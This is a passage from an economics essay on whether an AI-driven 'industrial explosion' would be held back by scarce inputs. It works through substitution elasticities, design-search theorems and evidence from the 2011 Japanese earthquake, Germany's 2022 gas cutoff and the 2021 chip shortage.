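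This reply is right about the model, but it doesn't show how much faster growth would be. Companies had the same incentive during the decades Jones and Tonetti use to set their numbers, so the historical rates already reflect how well human researchers aimed their work. Coey's argument requires AI to aim better than they did, or to put far more effort into each attempt. He suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier work and explore hypotheses more efficiently, which would change the parameters that make ideas hard to find. He would also model digital workers separately, since companies could increase their number much faster than the human population grows. He hasn't built such a model, and concedes that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building them.

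Efforts to relieve a bottleneck can also run into other bottlenecks. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it, which can create further bottlenecks there. It also says that research has become less productive in many fields, so a breakthrough takes more resources than it used to. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys growth models on both sides of this dispute. In work by the economist Benjamin Jones, the steps of research that are hard to improve limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. In another model, where innovations depend on one another in a network, growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Neither result settles how quickly a planner could relieve a particular shortage, since that depends on what the research has to do.

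### When people stop being the weak link

In a reply to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts much of their model but disputes its dates. The blogger expects general-purpose robots that work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, while Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation seems to put them in the 2040s or later. The blogger thinks this disagreement explains nearly all of the gap between the two growth forecasts, and that with the earlier date, growth would be at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

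The blogger argues that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. The blogger also notes that the tasks AI can complete on a computer have steadily grown longer, and claims that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. The argument depends mostly on this extrapolation. Robots need motors, hands and gearboxes as well as software, but the blogger regards the remaining work as fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

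Bayesian Investor overstates the case in arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The worked example at the start did not involve labour, and σ still determined how far output fell. General-purpose robots would change which input is scarce and how fast its supply can grow. The blogger still expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, mostly through energy and similar constraints. If so, the dispute is about physical inputs rather than workers, and Jones and Tonetti have no estimates for those inputs.

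### Experiments that still have to happen

Research also has weak links. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A superintelligent planner would, by assumption, make these decisions better than people do, so the remaining weak link would be running the experiments.

The formula for infinite automation gives a sense of how much that could matter. Suppose thinking makes up two thirds of the cost of research, and experiments the other third. Unlimited thinking would then raise research output by 60 percent at σ = 0.3 and triple it at σ = 0.5. Here σ describes how easily better thinking can replace experiments, by choosing more informative ones or by predicting results well enough to skip some. Nobody has measured it for a planner much better than any human engineer. It probably varies a lot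 by field, from high where theory is reliable to low where engineers still work by trial and error.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is optimistic about AI, but his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits on the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. The first matters most for redesign, because experiments on hardware and materials take time, and many have to happen in sequence, each building on the last. Running a million copies of an AI planner doesn't shorten such a sequence. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics. His position is compatible with a long initial delay followed by fast growth.

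In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast innovation can go, because developers have to learn from real use and can expand that use only as fast as safety allows. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles. This example is better evidence about products that can kill members of the public than about a gearbox inside a fenced-off factory, where a failure mostly costs money.

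Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems can't become good at most things without practising them in the real world. For most tasks, he argues, written sources contain descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, so learning more efficiently from text won't help. He gives the example of a language model that writes well about the board game Dominion but plays it badly. Simulation can't replace real practice either, he argues, because an AI with no access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving. He reports that even in coding, where automatic checks are unusually good, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one well-known benchmark.

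Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, and he writes about how AI gains skills, not how factories replace parts. His most ambitious argument applies poorly to parts. He holds that some data can't exist until a product is on the market, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing. Whether a rubber seal stays flexible in the cold depends on its chemistry, not on anyone's preferences, so a good enough simulation could in principle predict this. The narrower point about checking does apply, because engineers can trust such a simulation only after comparing it with measurements on similar materials under similar conditions. Those measurements already exist for a familiar rubber, but someone has to take them for a new compound.

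Reed's argument also weakens as an industrial explosion proceeds. He accepts that AI companies could rebuild parts of the economy themselves to give their systems the practice they need, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. A planner running a million robots would be rebuilding the economy in this way, and it would learn from every equipment failure. The need for practice would slow it most at the beginning, when it had few robots to learn from and parts were scarcest.

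## Whether a large choice of rigid designs makes production flexible

Jones and Tonetti treat σ as fixed, so in their model no amount of invention makes production itself more flexible. Two decades earlier, Jones had explained where σ might come from in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2004). That paper, the closest thing the optimists have to a formal proof of their view, starts from recipes that allow no substitution and proves that a firm free to pick the best of them can behave, on average, as if σ were 1.

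### Switching designs

A design here means a recipe for a product, with a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a factory makes electric motors from magnet metal and a bundle of everything else. It normally has 100 units of each, and it has three designs. Design A makes 1 motor per unit of metal and 1 per unit of everything else. Design B makes 2 motors per unit of metal but only 0.8 per unit of everything else, and design C makes 5 and 0.5.

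| Units of magnet metal | Motors with A | Motors with B | Motors with C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Within each design, the scarcest input limits output. A factory that knows only design A loses nine tenths of its output when it loses nine tenths of its metal, while a factory that knows all three designs loses half its output. All the flexibility comes from switching designs, because the proportions of inputs within each design stay fixed. The amount of flexibility depends on which designs exist, so Jones asks what a long list of them would look like.

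### The theorem

Let K be the supply of the scarce input and L the supply of everything else. Jones has capital and labour in mind, but the algebra holds for any two inputs, and Growiec (2011), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, extends this kind of result to any number of them. A single design i produces

Yᵢ = min(bᵢ·K, aᵢ·L)

where bᵢ is output per unit of the scarce input and aᵢ is output per unit of everything else.

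Researchers make N design attempts in total. Each attempt yields one design on average, and the actual number varies at random (it follows a Poisson distribution). The qualities a and b of each design are independent random draws from Pareto distributions:

P(aᵢ > a) = (γₐ/a)^α and P(bᵢ > b) = (γ_b/b)^β

Here γₐ and γ_b are the lowest values a design can have. The exponents α and β measure how quickly designs become rarer as they get better. Of the designs that yield at least 10 motors per unit of metal, half yield at least 20 if β = 1, but only one in 32 does if β = 5.

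A design produces more than some amount y only if both inputs stretch that far, which requires b > y/K and a > y/L. Because the draws are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

P(Yᵢ > y) = γ·K^β·L^α·y^−(α+β), with γ = γₐ^α·γ_b^β

With N attempts, the expected number of designs that beat y is N times this probability. For a Poisson count, the chance of finding none is e raised to minus the expected number, so

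P(best design ≤ y) = exp(−γ·N·K^β·L^α·y^−(α+β))

Statisticians call this a Fréchet distribution. Its average gives the theorem:

E[Y] = μ·(γ·N·K^β·L^α)^(1/(α+β))

The constant μ depends only on α + β, which must exceed 1 for the average to be finite. The exponents on K and L add up to 1, so this is the Cobb-Douglas function. The menu of designs therefore has σ = 1, even though each design in it has σ = 0.

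Jones also checked the result by simulation, this time giving each design a σ of 0.5 and letting firms run two designs side by side. With α = 5 and β = 2.5, the theorem predicts an exponent of one third on K. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.325, using a thousand cases with about 500 designs in each.

Individual cases scatter widely around that line because only a handful of designs are good enough to use. In another simulation covering 100 years, researchers discover more than a million designs, but firms stay with one for long stretches before production jumps to the next. The theorem gives only the average effect, whereas a real shortage affects one product with its own list of designs. When K halves, the output of the best design can fall by anything from nothing to a half.

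### What a shortage costs in design attempts

With α = β = 1, expected output is proportional to the square root of N·K·L. Halving K reduces output to 71 percent of its former level, whereas a single rigid design would leave 50 percent. Cutting K to a tenth leaves 32 percent instead of 10 percent.

More design effort can make up the rest. Output is unchanged if N·K^β is unchanged, so halving K requires 2^β times as many design attempts, and cutting K to a tenth requires 10^β times as many. N counts every attempt ever made, so doubling it requires as many new attempts as have already been made on the product. In Jones's long simulation, N grows by 10 percent a year, which doubles it in about seven years. The last column below gives the time for a planner that makes attempts at 100 times the initial pace.

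| β | Attempts needed if K halves | Attempts needed if K falls to a tenth | Time to offset the tenfold shortage at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 11 weeks |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 11 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 3 years |
| 2.5 | 5.7 times | 316 times | 32 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 10,000 years |

So the optimists' claim depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for parts or materials. Jones reports that studies of patent values and scientific productivity usually find exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, which would let a fast planner get around most severe shortages. He nevertheless uses 5 and 2.5 in his simulations. At an exponent of 1, a design that beats the previous best will typically be twice as good, and at 5 it will be about 15 percent better. Jones thinks very large jumps might be plausible for a single product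 but not for a whole economy. A shortage of one part concerns a single product, so the low exponents can't be dismissed. But they are based on money and publication counts, and a patent can be worth a lot without reducing the amount of magnet metal a product needs.

In an industrial explosion, the shortage also gets worse every year. If everything else doubles annually while the supply of K stays fixed, N has to grow by a factor of 2^β each year for output to keep doubling. At β = 1, N has to grow about a thousandfold over ten years, which a rapidly growing population of AI designers might manage. At β = 5, it has to grow by a factor of about 10^15 over the same period.

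The theorem also doesn't fit parts that are cheap but essential. In a Cobb-Douglas function, an input's exponent equals its share of costs, so the example with α = β = 1 describes an input that takes up half the budget. The missing part in the first worked example made up 1 percent of costs. To give it an exponent of 0.01, β would have to be about a hundredth of α. A tenfold shortage would then reduce output by only 2 percent, but only if designs that use very little of the part are extremely common. With α at 1, about 98 percent of the designs that use no more than a given amount of the part per unit of output would also use no more than a tenth of that amount. This is implausible for brake controllers, which can have a low share of costs because they are cheap to make, even though cars are very hard to build without them.

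### Heights and incomes

The proof depends mainly on the assumption of a Pareto distribution, which Jones defends by comparing incomes, which behave like a Pareto distribution, with heights, which don't. If we draw Americans at random and keep track of the highest income so far, the chance that a new record beats the old one by more than 5 percent is about the same whether the old record is high or low. With height, that chance falls as the record rises, and no one is ten feet tall.

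Jones thinks ideas resemble incomes mainly because of a result by the economist Samuel Kortum. In a model where growth comes from searching for better ideas, growth can stay steady only if the chance of a 5 percent improvement doesn't depend on how good the current best idea is. If good ideas become rare faster than that, growth fades to zero. The direct evidence is weaker. In one study Jones cites of German and American patents, a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents well, meaning those worth more than 100,000 marks or $500,000, but a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, seems to fit the full range better.

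Kortum's argument also concerns the productivity of the whole economy, which can keep growing as production shifts to new products after the old ones stop improving. It doesn't follow that the output from a kilogram of one metal in one kind of motor can increase forever.

Suppose instead that b has a physical maximum, b_max. Output can then never exceed b_max·K, however large N is. If no motor design can get more than three times today's output from each unit of the metal, a good enough design can fully offset a halving of supply. But when supply falls to a tenth, output is at most 30 percent of normal, and more designs would not raise that limit. Further search would also make production more rigid. As N grows, designers find recipes that need less and less of everything else, until output is very close to b_max·K and only the scarce metal limits it. Halving K then halves output, just as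 under fixed proportions.

Materials scientists would have to judge how close b already is to such a maximum. But the maximum limits only designs that use the input. Jones's model is too pessimistic here, because a Pareto draw can be very large but never infinite, so every design in the model needs at least a little K. Some real designs need none. Cars, for example, had brakes long before they had electronic brake controllers. A maker that goes back to such a design loses some quality or has to put in extra effort elsewhere, but it no longer depends on the supply of controllers.

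### When good designs are good at everything

Design C in the motor factory is valuable because it uses magnet metal very efficiently, though it uses everything else inefficiently. The theorem depends on having many lopsided designs like this, and the assumption that a and b are independent guarantees them. In an early draft, the economist Jakub Growiec (2006) points out that Jones gives no reason for this assumption and that there is no evidence on how the two qualities are related. Growiec gives the example of a transport company choosing trucks. Some trucks need fewer drivers and others need less capital, but after a breakthrough, new trucks may be larger, faster and more economical at the same time.

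In the published version, Growiec, in *A New Class of Production Functions and an Argument Against Purely Labor-Augmenting Technical Change*, lets the two draws depend on each other. He uses a standard statistical device called a Clayton copula, in which one number δ sets the strength of the dependence. If each design is rigid and the two Pareto exponents are equal, choosing the best design produces a CES function with

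σ = 1/(1 + α·δ)

When δ = 0, the draws are independent and σ is 1, as in Jones. When δ is positive, σ is below 1. When δ is negative, σ is above 1, but progress eventually stops because any further improvement in the use of one input would worsen the use of the other.

σ can fall a lot even if there is only weak dependence between how well a design does with the metal and how well it does with everything else. One measure of this dependence is the probability that, of two designs picked at random, the one that does better with the metal also does better with everything else. If the draws are independent, that probability is 50 percent. With α at 5, σ falls to 0.5 when the probability is 55 percent and to 0.2 when it is 64 percent. With α at 1, the same values of σ require 67 and 83 percent. In the first worked example, 92 percent of output remained with σ at 0.5, but only 32 percent with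 σ at 0.2. Modest positive dependence seems likely, since better simulation or a more careful engineering team would improve most aspects of a design together. The probabilities given here assume a Clayton copula, in which the very best designs tend to be good at everything, and would differ under another pattern of dependence.

Growiec's 2011 paper derives a lower σ from a different model that suits cars and robots better. He assumes that a technology has many components that must all work together, so its quality equals that of its worst component. As the number of components grows, the distribution of this minimum approaches a Weibull distribution for a broad range of component distributions. If each design is rigid, the full set of designs then has σ = 1/(1 + α), where α is now the shape parameter of the Weibull distribution. Growiec argues that α should usually be 1, which gives σ =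 0.5.

This supports the optimists' case, since a σ of about 0.5 was nearly enough to eliminate the shortage of a cheap part. But a Weibull curve with α = 1 has a much thinner tail than a Pareto curve. The best output found grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so if a search starts with a thousand attempts, doubling output by search alone takes a million, and doubling it again takes a trillion. Growiec admits that it is extreme to assume output depends entirely on the worst component, because strength in one respect can often make up for weakness in another.

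### Knowing where to look

Jones's researchers search at random, so they can't set out to find a design that saves magnet metal. They find one only if they make enough attempts to happen upon it. Coey expects AI researchers to do the opposite, and Jones's assumption understates what a competent planner could do.

In Jones's formula, the lowest possible thrift, γ_b, always appears multiplied by K, so raising γ_b tenfold has exactly the same effect as a tenfold larger supply. A planner could achieve this if it knew enough physics to rule out every design below the higher threshold before trying it. This knowledge is worth ten times as many attempts at β = 1 and 100,000 times as many at β = 5. So when good designs are very rare, a planner gains far more from a reliable theory of where they are than from searching faster.

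In Growiec's 2011 model, research can target one input. Each input has its own parameter, proportional to the average quality of the ideas for using it. Doubling the scarce input's parameter exactly offsets a halving of its supply, at any σ. So even very rigid production can escape a shortage if researchers can improve the typical design fast enough. The model doesn't specify how long such a doubling takes, and it puts no physical limit on the parameter.

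Both kinds of gain depend on what an attempt involves. If the planner can calculate a and b accurately, an attempt takes only a little computing time, and N can grow as fast as the supply of chips. If engineers have to build a motor and run it to learn how good it is, N can grow only as fast as workshops and test benches allow. A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises N only slightly, though it may still help engineers choose better motors to build.

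### From a design to a running factory

In the theorem, once a firm finds the right design, it immediately uses it for every unit it makes, at no extra cost. Jones defends this by arguing that an idea isn't used up when someone applies it, so a firm should be able to use its best idea everywhere. He contrasts his result with Hendrik Houthakker's classic result from the 1950s, which also derived a Cobb-Douglas function from rigid recipes with Pareto-distributed qualities. In Houthakker's version, each recipe belongs to a firm with limited capacity, and the only way to produce more is to bring in worse firms.

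Jones is right about ideas, but Houthakker's version better describes the first months of a shortage, when everyone in the industry may know about design C but all the production lines are set up for design A. An earlier draft of the theorem, *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones 2003), is more explicit about time. In that draft, substitution is hard in the short run, and σ reaches 1 only in the long run, once firms have discovered and implemented the new techniques. Jones compares this to models in which a firm can choose any mix of capital and labour before it builds a machine, but cannot change it afterwards.

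*Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) models the cost of switching. Firms again choose from a menu of techniques, but changing technique is costly, so they do it gradually. Immediately after a shock, σ is that of the technique already in use. It then rises as firms adjust. If the menu has the shape that Jones derives, σ ends at 1, whatever its starting value between 0 and 1.

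When the supply of magnet metal halves, a motor factory with one rigid design immediately loses half its output, however many other designs its engineers have on file. With α = β = 1, it can expect to recover to 71 percent of its original output after it has changed its tooling and shown that the new motors work. Extra design attempts can raise that level, but they shorten the wait only to the extent that the new design is quicker to test and build.

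## How much substitution has followed real supply shocks

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami off north-eastern Japan cut many American factories off from their Japanese parts. The American factories were undamaged and nobody had prepared for the shortage, so it came close to an experiment on what happens when one input disappears. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used the shortage to measure σ over the following six months.

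### Six months after the earthquake

Boehm and colleagues matched US Census data and import records with directories that list firms' foreign parents. The most exposed firms were the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Inputs from Japan made up nearly 22 percent of their costs, compared with 1 percent at other firms. The Census doesn't record most firms' monthly output, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico to estimate it.

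The subsidiaries' imported inputs and output both fell relative to those of other multinationals of similar size and industry, by about the same percentage and with no lag. In May, output was 53 percent below its earlier trend. Carmakers' published monthly production fell by a similar percentage. Honda, Toyota and three other Japanese carmakers had been making about 12,200 vehicles a month at the average North American plant, and in May that average fell by about 7,200. Production returned to trend only in September.

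If output falls one for one with the supply of parts, that suggests fixed proportions, but only if the firms kept their other inputs. A firm that cuts its workforce in proportion to the missing parts will shrink one for one at any elasticity of substitution (σ). Boehm and colleagues found that firms did not cut their American workforce much, so the fall in output is some evidence about σ. If inputs worth 22 percent of costs fall by half while everything else stays in place, then under the CES formula output falls by 14 percent at σ = 1, 31 percent at σ = 0.2, and 50 percent at σ = 0.

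For a more exact estimate, they worked out each firm's normal mix of inputs in the six months before the earthquake. They then looked for the elasticities that best explained its output in the six months afterwards, when the mix was abnormal. The sample had only 550 firms, but these accounted for over 80 percent of American imports of Japanese intermediate inputs. For the Japanese subsidiaries, σ was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and labour and capital. Other firms switched between materials more easily, with a σ of 0.4 to 0.6, but were almost as rigid in replacing materials with labour and capital.

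Boehm and colleagues attribute the subsidiaries' rigidity to specialised parts bought from their own corporate groups and to the small number of suppliers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the non-multinational firms bought almost nothing from sister companies and still had a σ of only about 0.4.

Timing is another likely reason firms substituted so little. American imports from Japan had recovered by July. A carmaker that expects its usual part back in three months has little reason to spend those months designing and testing another one, so the estimates may partly reflect a choice to wait. Boehm and colleagues warn that a measured σ depends on the length and kind of shock. A superintelligent planner would face the same choice, though it would redesign more often if it could finish sooner.

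Economists who traced the same earthquake's effects through supply chains inside Japan found more flexibility. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) places Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), the published version of the American study, close to the Leontief case. For Japan, it reports that Carvalho and colleagues (2021) estimated a σ of 1.2 between inputs a firm buys from different suppliers, and 0.6 between all bought-in inputs and the firm's labour and capital.

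The elasticities of 1.2 and 0.2 may be compatible. The Japanese estimate of 1.2 covers a full year, and two suppliers to the same firm may make similar products, in which case Baqaee and Farhi would expect a high elasticity.

### Parts with few alternatives

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested whether specialised inputs are harder to replace, using major natural disasters in the United States over 30 years. They could tell who supplied whom because listed American companies have to report any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales. When a disaster hit the county where a supplier had its headquarters, they compared the customer's sales with those in the same quarter a year earlier.

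Customers' sales growth dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, a large drop given that the affected suppliers provided only a small share of their inputs. Across the sample, each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among customers. Sales did not later rise above normal to compensate, so the customers seem to have lost them for good. In an industrial explosion, such a loss would compound because lost output can't be reinvested.

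Customers' sales fell significantly only when the disaster hit a supplier of specialised inputs. The study used three measures of how specialised a supplier was: whether its type of product had a standard international market, its research spending, and its patents.

The customers' other suppliers sold less, which is even better evidence of rigidity. If a factory could make up for a missing part by using more of something else, those suppliers should have sold more. The fall in sales is what we would expect if a carmaker without brake controllers also stops ordering wheels. Again, the effect appeared only when the missing input was specialised.

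Barrot and Sauvagnat's measurements are rough. They located each company by its headquarters, which may be far from its factories, although the average supplier in the sample had 60 percent of its employees at headquarters. This error probably makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. They also measured sales, which mix prices with quantities, and didn't estimate σ for each firm. Their results matched a model of the supply network when inputs from different suppliers were strong complements.

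In a VoxEU article, they expect similar losses inside a single firm when a disaster hits the division that makes a specialised part. If so, a planner that owned the whole supply chain would still be exposed. It could keep more stock or set up a second factory in advance, but common ownership alone would not make the part replaceable.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's gas shortage lasted longer and ended much better. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. In June 2022, Russia cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main direct pipeline, to 40 percent, and stopped them at the end of August.

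Bachmann and colleagues had predicted in March that a complete stop would cost Germany 1 to 3 percent of output in the first year. Their model gave at most 2.3 percent, which they rounded up to allow for effects it left out, such as households spending less on other goods. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, warned that a cutoff could destroy the country's prosperity.

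The German economy grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter, and then stagnated. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) conclude that the forecast of a 1 to 3 percent loss held up well. Moll and Schularick are judging a forecast they helped make, and growth figures can't show how the economy would have done with Russian gas. But if the cutoff had reduced output by 12 percent, Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12 percent, which Moll and colleagues reasonably call absurd. The outcome rules out the catastrophic forecasts much more clearly than it confirms the smaller loss.

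Their gas figures show how Germany closed the gap. The table compares July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of the three previous years, and expresses each change as a percentage of earlier gas consumption:

| Change | Percent of earlier consumption |
|---|---|
| Loss of Russian gas | −41 |
| More gas from other countries | +33 |
| Lower use by industry | +12 |
| Lower use by households and small businesses | +7 |
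| Lower use by power stations | less than +1 |
| Extra gas put into storage | −10 |

Most of the replacement was gas from other suppliers, with Norway providing about half of it and tankers of liquefied gas most of the rest, so it is not evidence about σ between gas and other inputs. The replacement also depended on other countries using less gas. Demand across the European Union fell by 18 percent, and Zachmann thought Germany would have suffered greatly on its own. If an industrial explosion used up the whole world's supply of some input, there would be no other supplier to turn to.

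Mild weather contributed little. Moll and colleagues compare 2022 with the long-run warming trend and attribute 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that Germany saved that year, or less than 13 percent, to temperature. Much of the households' saving probably came from turning down the heating or leaving rooms unheated, which means going without heat rather than substituting another source. Some households did substitute, by buying wood-pellet stoves.

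German gas stores were about 65 percent full at the end of the winter. Moll and colleagues calculated that they would still have been about 25 percent full if Russian deliveries had stopped in April, which is evidence against the argument that Germany survived only because it kept stockpiling Russian gas until August. They subtracted the April to August deliveries from storage and assumed that nobody would have saved more gas in response to the earlier cutoff. If anything, the calculation therefore underestimates how much gas would have been left, though prices might have risen further.

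Substitution failed most clearly in the power stations. The electricity system can normally save gas by burning more coal, and in a follow-up paper from August 2022, several of the forecasters had allowed for a 45 percent cut in the power stations' gas use. The actual cut was 2 percent. Maintenance problems had reduced French nuclear output, drought had reduced hydropower, and Europe needed its gas-fired stations to make up the difference. The technology for switching fuels existed, but the substitutes were scarce too. Substitutes would probably often be scarce in an economy where demand for everything doubles each year.

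### Using less gas or making fewer goods

German industry used 26 percent less gas, and the main dispute is over how much of this was substitution. If industry needed gas in fixed proportion to output, as the Leontief view assumes, production should also have fallen by about 26 percent. It declined only slightly, which Moll and colleagues treat as strong evidence against that view.

But output in the energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, basic metals and paper, fell by close to 20 percent. These industries make up only 16 percent of German industrial production, so the total barely changed, but they use a lot of gas. Moll and colleagues cite research showing that just 300 products account for about 90 percent of industrial gas consumption. If production of those 300 also fell by 20 percent, and each tonne took as much gas as before, lower production would explain 18 of the 26 percentage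 points. By this rough estimate, only about a third of industry's saving came from making the same goods with less gas.

Moll and colleagues didn't yet have gas figures for each industry, but they guessed that the energy-intensive industries had cut their gas use by more than 26 percent. If so, even those industries had some flexibility.

Economists who discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution were less impressed by the fall in energy-intensive output. Elaine Buckberg thought some of it probably came from production moving abroad. Angelos Theodorakopoulos argued that buying gas-intensive materials from other countries isn't real independence if the sellers rely on Russian gas themselves. He also distinguished lasting changes from temporary ones, in which firms and households consume less or run down stocks, then return to their old habits.

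BASF's ammonia production illustrates the disagreement. Making ammonia takes a lot of gas, so BASF sharply reduced production at its German site in Ludwigshafen and imported ammonia from its plants abroad, including in the United States. The imports were a nearly perfect substitute for German factories that needed ammonia, which explains why the shortage didn't spread from chemicals to the rest of industry. But globally, the switch mostly moved gas consumption from one continent to another. A planner running a worldwide build-up would gain from shifting production this way only while some region still had gas to spare.

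There were also cases of substitution in the strict sense. In one of the 36 examples of adaptation that Moll and colleagues collected, a glassmaker switched its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

The price of gas gives a rough estimate of σ for the whole country. German spending on gas rose from about 1 percent of total expenditure to about 4 percent, while consumption fell by a fifth. The price must therefore have risen about fivefold relative to everything else. Dividing the logarithm of the change in quantity by the logarithm of the change in price gives

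σ ≈ ln(1/0.8) / ln(5) ≈ 0.14

This figure reflects unheated bedrooms and idle ammonia plants as well as converted furnaces. It may also be too low, because the 4 percent was a monthly peak and many households kept paying old prices for months. Even so, it is no higher than the 0.2 that Boehm and colleagues found for the Japanese subsidiaries. Germany did well mainly because gas was a small part of its spending and it had to give up only a fifth of its supply. At σ = 0.14, the CES formula gives an output loss of about 0.5 percent for such a shortage, but if the same economy had only a tenth of its gas, output would fall to 21 percent of normal.

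The harm from losing an input also depends on its share of spending. Moll and colleagues calculate that at σ = 0.05, losing a fifth of an input reduces output by 2.7 percent if the input is 1 percent of spending, and by 4.5 percent if it is 2 percent. They give this as one reason the oil shocks of the 1970s did more harm than the gas cutoff. World spending on oil rose from about 1.5 to 7 percent of GDP in those years, twice gas's peak share in 2022.

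### What the extra time is for

Substitution can become much easier over several years. At the Brookings discussion, Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan described a model that uses separate short-run and long-run elasticities from trade research. In the model, inputs that are complements in the short run later become substitutes (σ rises above 1), so a scarce input no longer caps growth. But trade elasticities measure how readily buyers switch between supplier countries, so they are weaker evidence that manufacturers can learn to do without a material.

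Averages can also mislead in either direction. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) estimates a separate elasticity for each American sector. It finds that the median is higher than the single figure economists usually apply to all sectors, so the typical sector is more flexible than earlier work implied. This gives only limited support to the view that substitution could get around bottlenecks, because a bottleneck would form in one of the least flexible sectors.

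Even the glassmaker probably couldn't have switched its furnaces to oil immediately. How much a superintelligent planner could speed up such changes depends on what makes them slow.

Design work doesn't seem to have been the main cause of delay in Germany. Engineers already knew that furnaces can burn oil and that ships can carry ammonia. In July 2022, BASF told investors that it could keep Ludwigshafen running on half its maximum gas demand, months after its chief executive had warned of ruin. Moll and colleagues suspect that business leaders exaggerated their dependence on Russian gas because it was cheap and they wanted to keep buying it. A planner with direct access to the plants' data could have learned sooner how much gas they needed, and might have found further savings that no engineer had thought of.

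Prices and contracts caused longer delays. German gas suppliers often bill only once a year, and the higher prices didn't reach a substantial share of consumers until the autumn. The government then chose to pay households and firms a lump sum based on their past consumption instead of capping the price, so anyone who used less gas still saved its full market price. Boehm and colleagues thought it unlikely that firms with existing contracts could quickly change their orders for other inputs after the earthquake. A planner with authority over the whole economy could avoid most of these delays by telling each user on the first day how much to save.

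Building new equipment is harder to speed up. Germany had no liquefied gas terminal of its own when the war began. The government cleared away most of the paperwork and approved new floating terminals in May 2022, much faster than its usual procedure allows, but the first didn't open until 17 December, seven months later. The new terminals directly delivered only about 3 percent of earlier gas consumption that winter. Most of the extra liquefied gas came through terminals that neighbouring countries had built years before.

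German factories hardly had to test replacements, because gas from Norway and ammonia from America are much the same as what they were already using. But a carmaker has to show that a specialised part from a new supplier works in the car. This may be much of the reason the earthquake halted assembly lines while most of German industry kept running. The studies can't confirm it, because they measure the total adjustment and not how long each step took. Another participant at Brookings, Benjamin Harris, asked why the semiconductor shortage had done so much more economic damage than the loss of Russian gas, and the need to test replacements is one plausible answer.

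## Replacing scarce chips in cars and telecoms equipment

A shortage of computer chips idled car factories around the world in 2021. That September, the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that the industry would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles that year, nearly twice its May forecast (*Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*, 2021). Yet Tesla sold almost twice as many cars in 2021 as in 2020. Its managers partly credited engineers who had switched its cars to chips that were still for sale, which makes Tesla the obvious case to study for quick substitution of a specialised part.

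### From a new chip to a working car

Some of the chips Tesla had to replace were microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip, with their own processor, memory and connections to sensors and motors. A car contains many controllers, which are boxes of electronics built around these chips. Each controller does a job like firing the airbags or assisting the steering.

The easiest option is a drop-in replacement, which is a chip from the same family, perhaps with more memory, that fits the old one's place on the circuit board and runs the old code. A chip from another manufacturer rarely fits so well. It may have 100 pins instead of 64, or the same number in a different order, so that the board would supply power to a pin meant for a signal. It may also be built for 3.3 volts when the rest of the board runs at 5, and a 5-volt signal can destroy its inputs. Engineers can add a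 small component to convert the voltage, if that component isn't also scarce.

Differences like these usually require a new circuit board. Engineers have to redraw the copper tracks, order the bare boards, get a factory to solder the parts on, and check the result for electrical interference. A superintelligent planner might draw the board in minutes, but a factory would still have to make it.

A replacement microcontroller may also have different peripherals, the circuits that measure voltages, keep time and exchange messages with the car's other controllers. Suppose the old chip divides a 5-volt sensor signal into 4,096 steps and the new one into 1,024. The smallest change the controller can detect grows from 1.2 to 4.9 thousandths of a volt. This probably doesn't matter for a seat heater, but it could for the steering.

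The firmware, the software that runs directly on the chip, also has to change. The code that decides how much to assist the steering can often move to the new chip almost unchanged, but the code that operates the peripherals usually needs rewriting because each family of chips has its own commands. Even correctly rewritten code may run at a different speed, which is a problem for a controller that has to react within a thousandth of a second.

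Finally, engineers validate the new controller in the car, checking that it works with everything else, in heat and cold, under vibration, and when the battery voltage drops. Industry standards also require stress tests of the chip itself.

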